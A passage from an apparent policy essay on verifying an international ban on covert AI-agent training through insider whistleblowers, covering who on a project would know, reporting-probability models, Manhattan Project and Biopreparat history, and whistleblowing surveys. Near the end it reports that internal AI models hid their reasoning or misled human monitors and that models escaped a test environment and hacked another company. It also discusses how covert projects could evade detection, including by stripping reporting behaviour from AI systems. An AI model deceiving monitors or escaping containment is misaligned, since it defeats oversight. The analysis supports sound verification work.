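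The builder writes tasks and the tests that decide whether the model has succeeded. They could truthfully report that since a certain date they have built tasks in which the model reconciles a company's accounts or runs a machine learning experiment. They could add that the model must finish the whole job alone to pass, and that no customer's code is involved. But they might not know whether anyone used these tasks for training. Developers also build tasks to measure what a model can do. Kuaishou, for example, made two internal benchmarks, one of them for tool use. A manager could therefore plausibly tell the builder that the accounting tasks were only for measuring the model.

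The contractor reads records of the model's attempts and marks the mistakes. Kuaishou's team used marked records like these to train a second model that judges the first. The contractor could describe the marking instructions and report having seen a model work through dozens of steps on subjects from tax to travel without consulting anyone. They might not know which company owned the model or how that company used their marks. A contractor who received only coding records would have nothing suspicious to report, because the instructions for a lawful coding assistant would penalise the same mistakes, such as skipping the tests after a fix.

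The cluster engineer keeps the chips and sandboxes running. They could report how many chips the project used, on what dates and for what declared purpose, and could probably tell that it was training a model and not just running one. They would rarely need to read the tasks, but a fault might make them look. Kuaishou's team found that about 16 per cent of a sample of early attempts had at least one failure caused by the sandbox, and it traced some of the trouble to disks almost filled by software images. An engineer clearing such a disk might wonder why a coding project needed a travel-booking service, but the reason could be innocent, since some customers write travel software. Scher sees a similar limit in automated monitoring of chips, which would look at signs such as power draw and memory use. He thinks most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce this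 way.

None of the three could truthfully say that the company was training an autonomous general agent, but their combined statements come close to showing it. The builder knows what the tasks were, the contractor knows that a model attempted similar ones, and the cluster engineer knows that a training run took place at the time. They lack proof that the run used those tasks. A configuration file listing the tasks would prove it, and an engineer on the reinforcement learning team could probably find that file quickly. An official would learn much more by asking the three what they had worked on than by asking whether the company had broken the rule, which none of them could answer with certainty.

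### Bright lines or reasonable belief

A treaty could make reporting easier by setting limits that an employee can check without judging anyone's purpose. Scher and colleagues propose computing limits of this kind. They calculate that sixteen H100 chips at half their capacity would take about a week to reach their draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, and two years to reach its ban at 10²⁴. A cluster engineer who knows the number of chips and the dates of a run can therefore work out roughly whether it was legal.

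A tools-only rule would need different limits, such as a maximum number of tool calls or a list of permitted fields. One possible model is Scher's suggestion that code make up no more than 5 per cent of the training data, which is intended to stop anyone developing an AI that can do AI research. Staff who assemble the data could measure the share of code, but the limit would probably also ruin legal coding assistants.

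Bright-line rules fail mainly by missing violations. If the limit is 50 tool calls, a developer can train on 49, and an employee who can see that the developer aims to build a general agent has no breach to report. A very low limit would be harder to evade but would also prohibit ordinary coding work. Any limit will also go out of date. Scher and colleagues propose that a division of the treaty's technical body revise the definitions and answer researchers' questions about the boundary, as an American nuclear agency does for secret weapons data.

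A registration requirement may define a violation better than any numerical threshold. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their plans for research near the boundary before they begin. A violation would then mean that either the authorities had misclassified the plan or the developer had evaded registration, and Scher calls such evasion a flagrant violation in itself. Staff would no longer have to decide what an agent is. The builder in the example would just have to notice that the registered plan mentions only code. Staff would need to be able to read the plan, much as Baker and colleagues want employees to see what their employer has declared. The plan must also be specific, because a phrase like "improving the assistant" would cover almost anything.

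The other remedy is a low legal standard. Many whistleblower laws already use a reasonable-belief standard, which protects a report, even if it proves wrong, as long as someone with the same information could sensibly have believed it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead protects people who "in good faith" provide "credible information" about actual, attempted or planned violations. The draft defines neither term, but good faith concerns the person's sincerity and credibility concerns the evidence. The builder would probably qualify under both standards. The contractor, who cannot name the company, might hold a reasonable belief but have no information that an official would call credible.

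The draft also makes credible information the condition for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If officials read the phrase strictly, an employee with a reasonable but unproven suspicion would lose protection. A loose reading could let weak suspicions lead to inspections, although the treaty's executive council would first have to agree by consensus. It would be safer to set a low standard for protecting the employee and a higher one for acting on the report.

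A low standard would lead to mistaken reports, because much legal work looks like agent training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If 2 per cent of them made a mistaken report each year, the verification body would receive 100, and if 10 per cent did, 500. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If one accurate report and 500 mistaken ones came from the same country, and officials could not rank them, the accurate one would have about a 4 per cent chance of leading to an inspection. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows how often staff would be wrong under such a rule. Officials could greatly improve the odds by comparing each report with the register before asking for an inspection.

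The reasonable-belief standard can also miss violations. It protects an employee who already suspects something, but a builder who believes the manager's claim that a task is for testing has no reason to report it. A builder who doubts the claim may still hesitate, because a court could decide that the manager's explanation made their belief unreasonable. Requiring developers to register testing tasks as well as training tasks would remove this difficulty, because the builder could then report an unregistered accounting task without having to show that the manager had lied about its purpose.

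## Estimating how many people know enough to report

A verification body that relies on insiders needs to estimate how many people on a hidden project could recognise the violation, and how likely it is that at least one of them will report it. The total number of staff is a poor guide to the first number. Biopreparat used cover stories to keep most of its 30,000 staff from learning what the agency was for, and the Manhattan Project hid its purpose from far more people.

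### What the Manhattan Project's workers knew

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), takes its figures from a once-secret personnel report. The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in 1944, but turnover was high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, an average of 20 per cent of construction workers left each month. By the end of 1946 the contractors had made about 610,000 hires, and Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people worked on the bomb before August 1945. Former staff can report a secret as easily as current staff, so turnover adds possible sources even when the number of staff stays the same.

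Few of these people knew much they could report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted on strict compartmentalisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) credits the project with pioneering or refining the practice, which became a model for later secret programmes. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, only project officials and top scientists knew its purpose. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and learned only that it was secret.

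Groves also tried to limit what outsiders could work out. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. But newspapers near Oak Ridge could print social notes about its employees because, as Groves explains in a passage reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, a complete ban would have drawn local attention.

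Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was the exception to compartmentalisation. Its scientists could discuss the whole problem with one another because they could hardly have designed the weapon otherwise. Security officers instead relied on isolation, and they listened to telephone calls and read the mail. Wellerstein estimates that the laboratory had a couple of thousand staff at most, or about 0.4 per cent of everyone who worked on the bomb.

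The most damaging leaks came from that small group. At least three of its members, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, gave secrets to the Soviet Union. Despite all their snooping, Groves's security forces caught no spies there, as *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out.

Careless talk was much more common than spying. The official history, quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve*, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk from September 1943, or about three for every thousand people who worked on the bomb. Some of the talk was between family members. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published a story about Los Alamos. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's view that the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington.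 Groves recalled several breaches, including a radio programme about the possibility of an atomic explosion, but none of them attracted much interest as far as he could discover. Loose talk did little harm to the secret, at least in public, because few listeners knew what to make of it.

The project is better evidence of who knew than of who would report a violation. Its workers were helping to win a war and were not breaking any agreement, so most had no reason to inform on it.

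### Counting insiders at an AI company

A frontier AI company probably resembles Los Alamos more than Oak Ridge, because many of its staff understand a good deal of each other's work. Lists of contributors give a rough idea of the numbers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names in the "Contributions" section of the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The papers list 85, 222 and 712 of these people, respectively, as core contributors.

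These figures count credited contributors, not people who could recognise a violation. Companies differ in whom they credit, so Gemini's longer list doesn't show that it had four times as many insiders as GPT-4. The GPT-4 count leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. All three counts probably omit construction and maintenance crews, suppliers and product staff, some of whom could report a hidden data centre. But a credited contributor may have worked on one part of the model without learning what the rest was for. Under a tools-only rule, the core contributors are probably the better starting point, though even some of them might not know the full list of training tasks.

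A company hiding a project would also involve fewer people than one preparing a public launch. Companies already limit who knows about some commercial projects. OpenAI reportedly let staff discuss its o1 model in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for the project. A similar rule could hide agent training from most of a company, although Baker and colleagues note that finance, procurement and legal staff might still learn of an undeclared chip purchase.

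Another approach is to count the people whom a hidden project could recruit. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, suggests that only hundreds are critical. A guess in the post is that if the top 500 stopped work, progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, whose skills a state might need to defeat monitoring devices in chips.

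These figures help a verification body decide whom to contact, but they don't show how many people know about a particular project.

### The chance that at least one insider reports

Suppose that *n* informed insiders each have a chance *p* of reporting in any one year. Each stays silent for that year with probability 1 − *p*. For the secret to last *t* years, all of them must stay silent every year, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). The chance of at least one report is therefore:

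1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If *p* is 1 per cent, 300 insiders give a 95 per cent chance of a report within a year, 30 give 26 per cent and 10 give 10 per cent. For a given *p*, the chance depends only on *nt*, the total number of person-years for which people hold the secret, so ten insiders over three years are as likely to produce a report as thirty over one year.

But 1 per cent is only an assumption, and Biopreparat provides one check on it. If we count Vladimir Pasechnik as the only major defector among about 30,000 staff over fifteen years, there was one report in 450,000 person-years, which makes *p* about 2 in a million.

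This figure is far too low for the people who knew what Biopreparat was doing, because it includes staff who knew too little to report anything. If we count only the estimated 200 who officially knew the purpose, there was one report, Pasechnik's, in 3,000 person-years, so *p* was about 1 in 3,000. The agency also took years to reach full size, so the true number of person-years was smaller and *p* somewhat higher.

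A single defector is weak evidence for any rate. With one report in 3,000 person-years, the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. Los Alamos gives a higher estimate of roughly 1 in 1,300 a year, based on three spies among some 2,000 people over about two years. But those spies had a foreign government eager to hear from them, and they sympathized with it politically.

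The table shows how much the result depends on *p*. It includes the 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and the 1,254 contributors to Gemini as examples of possible groups of insiders.

| Informed insiders | Chance of a report in a year if *p* is 1 in 100 | If *p* is 1 in 3,000 | If *p* is 1 in 450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| 30 | 26% | 1% | 0.007% |
| 85 | 57% | 3% | 0.02% |
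| 300 | 95% | 10% | 0.07% |
| 1,254 | over 99.9% | 34% | 0.3% |

At 1 in 3,000, a project with 300 informed insiders would have an even chance of lasting about seven years without a report. Neither Biopreparat nor the Manhattan Project offered its staff a protected way to report to an outside body, so an agreement that offered one might achieve a higher reporting rate. But a *p* of 1 per cent is a target for such a system, and neither case shows it is realistic.

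### When the formula misleads

The formula treats each insider's decision as independent, but colleagues share managers, pay, fears and beliefs about whether the project is justified. If every insider has a 2 per cent chance of reporting each year in half of all covert projects, and no chance in the other half, the average is still 1 per cent. But the chance that a project with 300 insiders produces a report within a year falls from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Adding more insiders barely helps, because in half of the projects nobody would report, whatever the project's size. A verification body should therefore worry more about whatever could silence a whole team at once than about differences between individuals.

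*p* may also change with *n*. A violator will first leave out the people it trusts least, so a smaller team is usually more loyal. If a project shrinks from 300 people to the ten most reliable, and their *p* is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the chance of a report in a year drops from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. If *p* had stayed at 1 per cent, the chance would have dropped only to 10 per cent.

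The best-known attempt to measure *p* is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, by the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), which aimed to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon come out. Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each case he took the number of staff and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least a half. This gave a *p* of about 4 in a million for the first two cases and 245 in a million for the FBI. With 300 insiders, the chance of a report in a year would be 0.1 per cent at the lower rate and 7 per cent at the higher.

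Grimes's formula differs slightly from the one above because it takes the chance that at least one person leaks in a year and uses it as the average number of leaks a year. The two are nearly equal when both are small, but the average can exceed one and the chance cannot. His formula therefore cannot give more than a 63 per cent probability of exposure in the first year, however many people know. For 300 insiders, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, it gives 61 per cent, while the formula above gives 95 per cent.

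Readers of the paper found a different mistake, which affected groups that shrink over time. Some of the curves showed the probability of past exposure falling as conspirators died, as if a leaked secret could become secret again (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes corrected this in *Correction* (2016) by adding up the risk over time. His main results were unaffected because they concerned groups of constant size. The correction is useful for AI projects, whose staff numbers would change with hiring and automation. Grimes later applied the corrected method to a growing group in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). With public health staff alone, the probability of exposure took 740 weeks to reach 95 per cent, but adding the rising number of researchers who published on the virus cut that to 97 weeks.

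The choice of cases is a more serious problem than the mathematics. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes *p* too high because it leaves out the secrets that never did, and nobody can count those. He also objects that Grimes used the size of whole institutions, which makes *p* too low. The PRISM estimate assumes that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about the programme. If 300 had known enough to expose it, *p* would have been about 4 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledges both difficulties and expects the true value to be higher than his lowest estimate. The data can't show whether he is right, because there are only three cases and their estimates of *p* differ by a factor of about sixty.

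Hagen's other main objection is that a single leak often changes nothing. Before Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's surveillance programmes with documents in 2013, the telephone technician Mark Klein had alleged in 2006 that AT&T was helping the agency collect data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney had also raised concerns. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. A group that included health service employees also sent two newspapers an editorial about it, with no result. These people reported to institutions that could ignore them. A verification body would have a duty to listen, but it might not believe them. If only one report in five led to action, the 300 insiders with a *p* of 1 per cent would have a 45 per cent chance of exposing the project within a year, instead of 95 per cent.

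The verification body would also have to guess *n* for a project it had not found. This makes the formula more useful for comparing possible rules and safeguards than for predicting whether a particular state is cheating. Silence is only weak evidence of compliance. If *p* is 1 in 3,000, a hidden project with 30 insiders would go unreported for five years about 95% of the time.

### What secrecy costs a project

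Reducing the number of insiders also reduces the number of people who can do the work. Suppose that building a covert agent takes 600 person-years of work by people who understand the project. Three hundred people could finish in two years, while thirty would need twenty years. Both projects have the same total exposure, and at a *p* of 1 in 3,000 each has an 18 per cent chance of producing a report. A small team is therefore safer only if its members are more loyal or more productive, or if it can give much of the work to people who don't know its purpose.

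Compartmentalisation does the last of these, but people who know only their own part of a project work more slowly and miss dangers. The physicist Richard Feynman later described a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing why. Once he got permission to tell them, they worked many times faster and improved the methods themselves. He also recalled that engineers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in ways that risked a chain reaction, because they did not know how a bomb worked. Los Alamos had to insist that they learn enough to make the plant safe. Feynman was a practised storyteller and told these stories decades afterwards, so he may have simplified the details.

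The Manhattan Project succeeded despite this waste. It grew from little more than theory in late 1942 to its peak workforce by mid-1944, and produced a working bomb a year later. But it had a wartime budget of about $2 billion, and its managers could replace the thousands of workers who left each month. A covert AI project would be less able to absorb such waste, especially if it had to hide its spending.

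Errors would also be harder to find in compartmentalised agent training. Kuaishou's developers found their sandbox faults by examining the model's attempts. If a violator kept its cluster engineers from seeing the tasks, it might take longer to find such faults, or might mistake them for failures of the model. Scher notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, but that inspectors could find these records. A project that avoided written records would be more likely to repeat its mistakes.

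An agreement could add to these difficulties. MIRI's post describes a list of approved training methods, which inspectors would use to check any declared run above 10²² FLOP. A covert team with a new algorithm could not test it at that scale without revealing it or using hidden chips. Getting enough hidden chips would involve more suppliers and technicians, any of whom might talk.

### How automation changes the estimate

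A violator could avoid much of this problem by having AI systems do the work. In the example above, if AI systems did nine-tenths of the 600 person-years of work, people would do only 60, and at a reporting rate of 1 in 3,000 per person-year, the chance of a report would fall from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. Compartmentalisation and automation could also reinforce each other, since a manager could give an AI system the whole plan without telling anyone else. The people who still knew the plan would mostly be leaders who had chosen to break the agreement.

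AI systems are also trivial to copy, as Scher points out, and much harder to detect than human researchers, particularly when they can run on consumer hardware. This gives governments a reason to act early. MIRI makes the same argument in its post, warning that verification may become much harder once AI systems can do research on their own.

Automation could also create a new kind of source. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Scher notes that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A violator could remove the reporting behaviour or train a system without it, but the person who did that work would then know enough to report. This safeguard would be weaker if the violator already had an unrestricted system that could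 do the work instead.

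## Predicting whether those who know will report

Cases such as Biopreparat suggest that insiders rarely talk, but they are too few to show which insiders will talk or what would change their minds. Organisational researchers have studied both questions since the 1980s, mostly among people who saw fraud or waste at work. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, two of the earliest, grouped the influences on a witness's decision into features of the person, the situation and the organisation.

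Much of the American evidence comes from surveys of federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which also hears their appeals. Its *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares 13,432 replies from 1992 with about 42,000 from 2010. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005) pools 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Oelrich's *Intention without action* (2021) surveys 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia.

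### Saying and doing

Most federal employees said they would be willing to report misconduct, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Yet in the Board's 1983 survey, 69 per cent of those who knew of misconduct had not reported it. At least half of the respondents to the 1958 poll said they would report secret nuclear weapons work, but that figure should be discounted similarly.

Oelrich compared real and imagined reporting decisions within one survey. He asked employees whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Of those who had, 233 said whether they had reported it. Another 935 imagined such a case and rated their likelihood of reporting it from 1 to 5. With an actual report counted as 5 and silence as 1, the people who had faced a real decision averaged 2.70, meaning that about 42 per cent had reported.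 Those who imagined one averaged 3.35. The two averages are only roughly comparable, because real decisions could score only 1 or 5. They also come from different people, so they don't show that anyone failed to do what they had said they would.

The two studies disagree about whether influences on reporting appear stronger in people's stated intentions than in their actions. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that characteristics of the person, the context and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intended than to actual reporting. Oelrich found the reverse for fear of retaliation, which he also measured on a five-point scale. Each extra point of fear lowered the reporting score by 0.32 in real cases, equivalent to about 8 percentage points off the chance of a report, but by only 0.08 in imagined ones. Part of that difference arose because real decisions could only score 1 or 5 and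 so were more spread out. After adjusting for the spread, fear was still about twice as strongly related to reporting in real cases. But the difference was no longer significant when he compared real decisions with only the firmest hypothetical answers. People probably underestimate how much fear will deter them from reporting, though the size of the error is uncertain.

Even in real cases, all the factors Oelrich measured together explained only about a fifth of the variation in who reported. A verification body could use such findings to make reporting more likely across a workforce, but not to predict which engineer will come forward.

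Most reports also stay inside the organisation. In 2010, 35 per cent of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing in the previous year said they had not reported it. A third had told their immediate supervisor, and 5 per cent had told their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The shares who went outside the agency, to Congress, the police, the news media, an advocacy group or one of two federal oversight offices, add up to about 6 per cent, which may count some people more than once.

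If the reporting rate *p* in the formula were that 6 per cent a year, the chance of at least one of 30 informed insiders reporting to an outside body within a year would be 84 per cent. At Biopreparat's rate of 1 in 3,000, the chance would be 1 per cent. The federal employees had legal protection and were mostly reporting waste, so their rate is probably close to the highest a verification body could expect from the staff of a secret project.

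### What makes a witness report

The Board asked its 2010 respondents what would affect their decision whether to report wrongdoing if they saw it the next day. The table gives the share who said each concern would matter to some or a great extent.

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Whether they had enough proof | 74% |
| Whether the matter was serious enough | 58% |
| Belief that nothing would be done | 54% |
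| Harm to relations with co-workers | 41% |
| Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |
| Belief that someone else had already reported it | 34% |
| Being seen as disloyal | 32% |

These are answers about an imagined case, so they probably understate fear.

When the Board asked what would encourage a report, 97 per cent said it would matter that the activity might endanger lives, and 92 per cent that it might cost the government a lot of money. An unauthorised agent may not have harmed anybody when an employee learns of it, so whether the employee thinks lives are at risk will depend on what they believe about AI, and two engineers on the same team may disagree. An agreement could reduce this problem by making clear that training an agent in secret is serious in itself, whatever the agent has done so far.

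Proof is harder to supply, as it was for the builder who could not show that anyone had trained a model on the accounting tasks. Under American law, federal employees need only a reasonable belief, yet three-quarters of the Board's respondents worried about proof. A low legal standard therefore won't help much unless employees know about it, and a register of approved plans would probably reassure them more.

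Doubt that a report would achieve anything has deterred people at least as much as fear. In 1983, 53 per cent of the employees who had stayed silent said they did so because nothing would be done, while 37 per cent cited reprisals. In 2010, 90 per cent of respondents said that knowing somebody would correct the problem would matter in deciding whether to report, and 62 per cent said the same of protection from reprisal. Only 16 per cent said a cash award would matter, although studies of rewards suggest that money influences people more than they admit. An international body has an advantage here because it does not answer to the employer, but it would lose that advantage if staff saw it receive reports and never request an inspection.

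The fear has some basis. Of the federal employees whose identity became known after they reported, 22 per cent said in 2010 that they had suffered a reprisal and 13 per cent that they had received a threat. Only 7 per cent said that management gave them credit. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) found that 55 per cent of identified reporters in 1980 said nothing had happened to them. By 2010 the share was 44 per cent. These figures probably understate the worst outcomes, because the surveys went only to current employees and so missed most people who had lost their jobs. In 2016, according to Federal News Network's *Employees tell MSPB they've seen or experienced more discrimination, whistleblower retaliation*, 46 per cent of employees had seen or experienced a prohibited personnel practice, up from 34 per cent in 2010, but this helps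 little in measuring reprisals because the category also covers nepotism and discrimination.

Oelrich's measure of fear combines worries about trouble at work, a poor investigation and a breach of confidentiality, so his results can't separate fear of punishment from doubt that reporting works. A verification body that protected its sources but ignored what they said might gain few extra reports.

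Support from an employer makes reporting more likely. Oelrich counted five signs that a company took misconduct seriously, such as a compliance officer, staff training and a likely warning for anyone who took a bribe. Each one went with a rise of about 15 percentage points in the chance of a real report. These measures did not reduce fear, so they may have worked by teaching people what to report and to whom. Among federal employees, 63 per cent thought their agency encouraged reporting, but only 22 per cent expected praise for doing it. In a covert project, the supervisors may be the people breaking the rule. The verification body would then need to train and encourage employees itself before the project began, while they still worked somewhere it could reach.

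Near and Miceli expected senior people to report more because they have more power, and the 2005 meta-analysis did find more actual reporting among long-serving employees. Oelrich found no effect of rank or length of service, even when he compared upper and top management with everybody else. Biopreparat's three known defectors were all managers, which seems to support Near and Miceli, but they also knew far more than ordinary staff, and Vladimir Pasechnik's rank got him the trip to France on which he escaped. Seniority may matter mainly because it gives people something to report and a chance to report it. A verification body should still cultivate senior staff because of what they know, but it shouldn't assume that they are braver than other staff.

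Loyalty to colleagues can discourage reporting or encourage it. In 2010, 64 per cent of federal employees who described reprisals said that co-workers or managers had shunned them, making shunning the most common reprisal. Someone on a close team therefore risks losing friends as well as a job. However, the 2005 meta-analysis found, to its authors' surprise, that people who were closer to the wrongdoer expressed a stronger intention to report. This finding concerns intentions, so it may not hold in real cases.

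One AI example shows how loyalty to colleagues can lead someone to speak. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter on AI whistleblowing, summarises an anonymous account by a self-described employee of the Chinese company Huawei. The writer alleged that one team had repeatedly taken trained models from competitors, first Alibaba's Qwen and then DeepSeek-V3, and presented the results as its own. Another team had struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's chips, and the writer wanted that work to succeed. Some of the allegations were hearsay, such as the claim that the first team trained on dirty data to hide traces of Qwen. A research group had separately found that one Huawei model closely resembled Qwen, but Huawei acknowledged only using open-source code. If the account is genuine, resentment of an unfair advantage led an insider to expose hidden training inside a Chinese company,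 though the training was a deception by the company rather than a project ordered by the state.

More witnesses can make each one less likely to report, because each can hope that somebody else will do it. Suppose that *n* insiders all want a violation exposed, that each values exposure at *b*, and that reporting costs the person who does it *c*, which is less than *b*. If they all behave alike, each must be indifferent between reporting and waiting. That happens when the chance that nobody else reports equals *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody at all reports is then:

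(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If the cost of reporting is half the benefit, the chance of at least one report is 75 per cent with two witnesses, 54 per cent with ten and 50 per cent with 300. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. The chance falls as the number of witnesses grows, whereas it rises in the earlier formula, which held each person's *p* fixed. The model assumes that insiders know how many others know, which compartmentalisation prevents. An engineer who thinks nobody else has noticed has a stronger reason to report, but is also easier to identify afterwards.

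### What AI staff have said and done

No published survey yet shows how many employees of the leading AI companies would report a violation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, has opened an anonymous survey with Coventry University to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about the concerns staff could raise, the barriers to raising them and the channels available. To screen out impostors, it includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. Staff choose whether to take part, however, so those who already have a grievance may still be overrepresented. Employers can also make such research difficult. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign about whistleblowing among its employees, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

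AIWI has also interviewed current and former staff, and its *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many of them do not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The appeal doesn't give the number of people interviewed. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. "AI workers" is a broad term that may include many people outside the leading laboratories. Still, an employee who won't raise a concern in a meeting seems unlikely to take it to a foreign inspector.

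Past events give AI staff reason to be cautious about reporting. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Koch sees a similar danger in OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

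AI insiders also tend to complain internally first. In most of the AI and technology cases that AIWI reviewed, people reported outside after failing to resolve the matter internally. The same was true of about three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Complaining internally first is reasonable when the managers don't know about the wrongdoing. On a covert project, an internal complaint would warn the violator, who could then move the employee or destroy the evidence before any inspector heard about the matter.

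People dissented openly far more in the summer and autumn of 2026 than this record would suggest. In July, more than 1,100 people signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, many of them staff at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* lists the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with the head of their company.

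In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused his company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within days his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Members of Congress from both parties called for new rules in response. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), based on interviews with a dozen employees across the leading companies, reported that Coxon had said openly what staff were already saying in private. "Jacob took the group chat public," one wrote. Some employees were urging their executives to pause development, and that same week Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

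Coxon gave up his job, a greater sacrifice than answering a survey. But he and the signatories were giving opinions about a danger that their employers also acknowledged, without having to reveal anything secret, and they had hundreds of colleagues on their side. An employee exposing secret training of AI agents would have to disclose confidential information, probably alone, and managers would have strong reasons to deny it. The evidence of willingness to report is therefore weak, although the dissent does show that many staff think lives are at stake, the motive federal employees rated highest.

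Open dissent could make a covert project harder to detect. A manager choosing its staff could leave out anyone who had signed an open letter. A researcher who resigns in protest also loses direct access to what the company does next. A verification body might therefore prefer a worried employee to stay and keep quiet in public.

Leaks about specific models come closer to the behaviour that matters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. IBTimes UK's *Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous To Release Safely* adds that, according to these sources, some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. If all the sources were among the roughly 5,000 technical staff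 at the top AI companies, about one in 200 had talked, some fifteen times the yearly rate estimated for Biopreparat's inner group. But they spoke anonymously to a journalist and were not accusing anyone of breaking a treaty. The companies had also partly admitted the problem, since OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

### Where the research may not apply

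The federal surveys are mainly about waste. In 2010, 39 per cent of those who had seen wrongdoing said the most serious case was a badly managed programme, while 5 per cent named a danger to public health or safety. Few people would defend waste on principle, but staff on a covert AI project might believe they were protecting their country from a rival that was also cheating, and their colleagues might regard a report as treason. The seriousness of the wrongdoing, the most helpful predictor of reporting in the surveys, could then discourage reports.

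It had also been illegal since 1978 to punish the federal employees for reporting. Oelrich provides some evidence from less open societies, since he found no significant difference in actual reporting between China, Russia and Germany. But he asked about economic crimes inside private companies, which the Chinese and Russian governments may also want to hear about. A Russian accountant who reports a bribe risks a career, while a scientist who reports a secret state laboratory to foreigners risks prison, and no survey has measured how much the risk of prison deters people.

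The surveys also covered ordinary workforces, not teams chosen for their loyalty. Choosing staff for loyalty would lower the reporting rate and might also change which factors predict reporting. If everyone on the project believes in it, better protection won't produce a report, because nobody wants to make one. Loyalty can fade, as Pasechnik's did, but he had run his institute for more than a decade before he left.

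The research applies best to an established company in an open society that hides agent training inside a legal tool programme. Many of its engineers would have joined before the ban to work on a lawful product, nobody would have vetted them for secrecy, and they could leave for another employer. The figures from federal agencies and private firms are a reasonable starting point for predicting whether those engineers would report, but not for predicting whether the staff of a closed state laboratory would.

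## Protecting company employees who report

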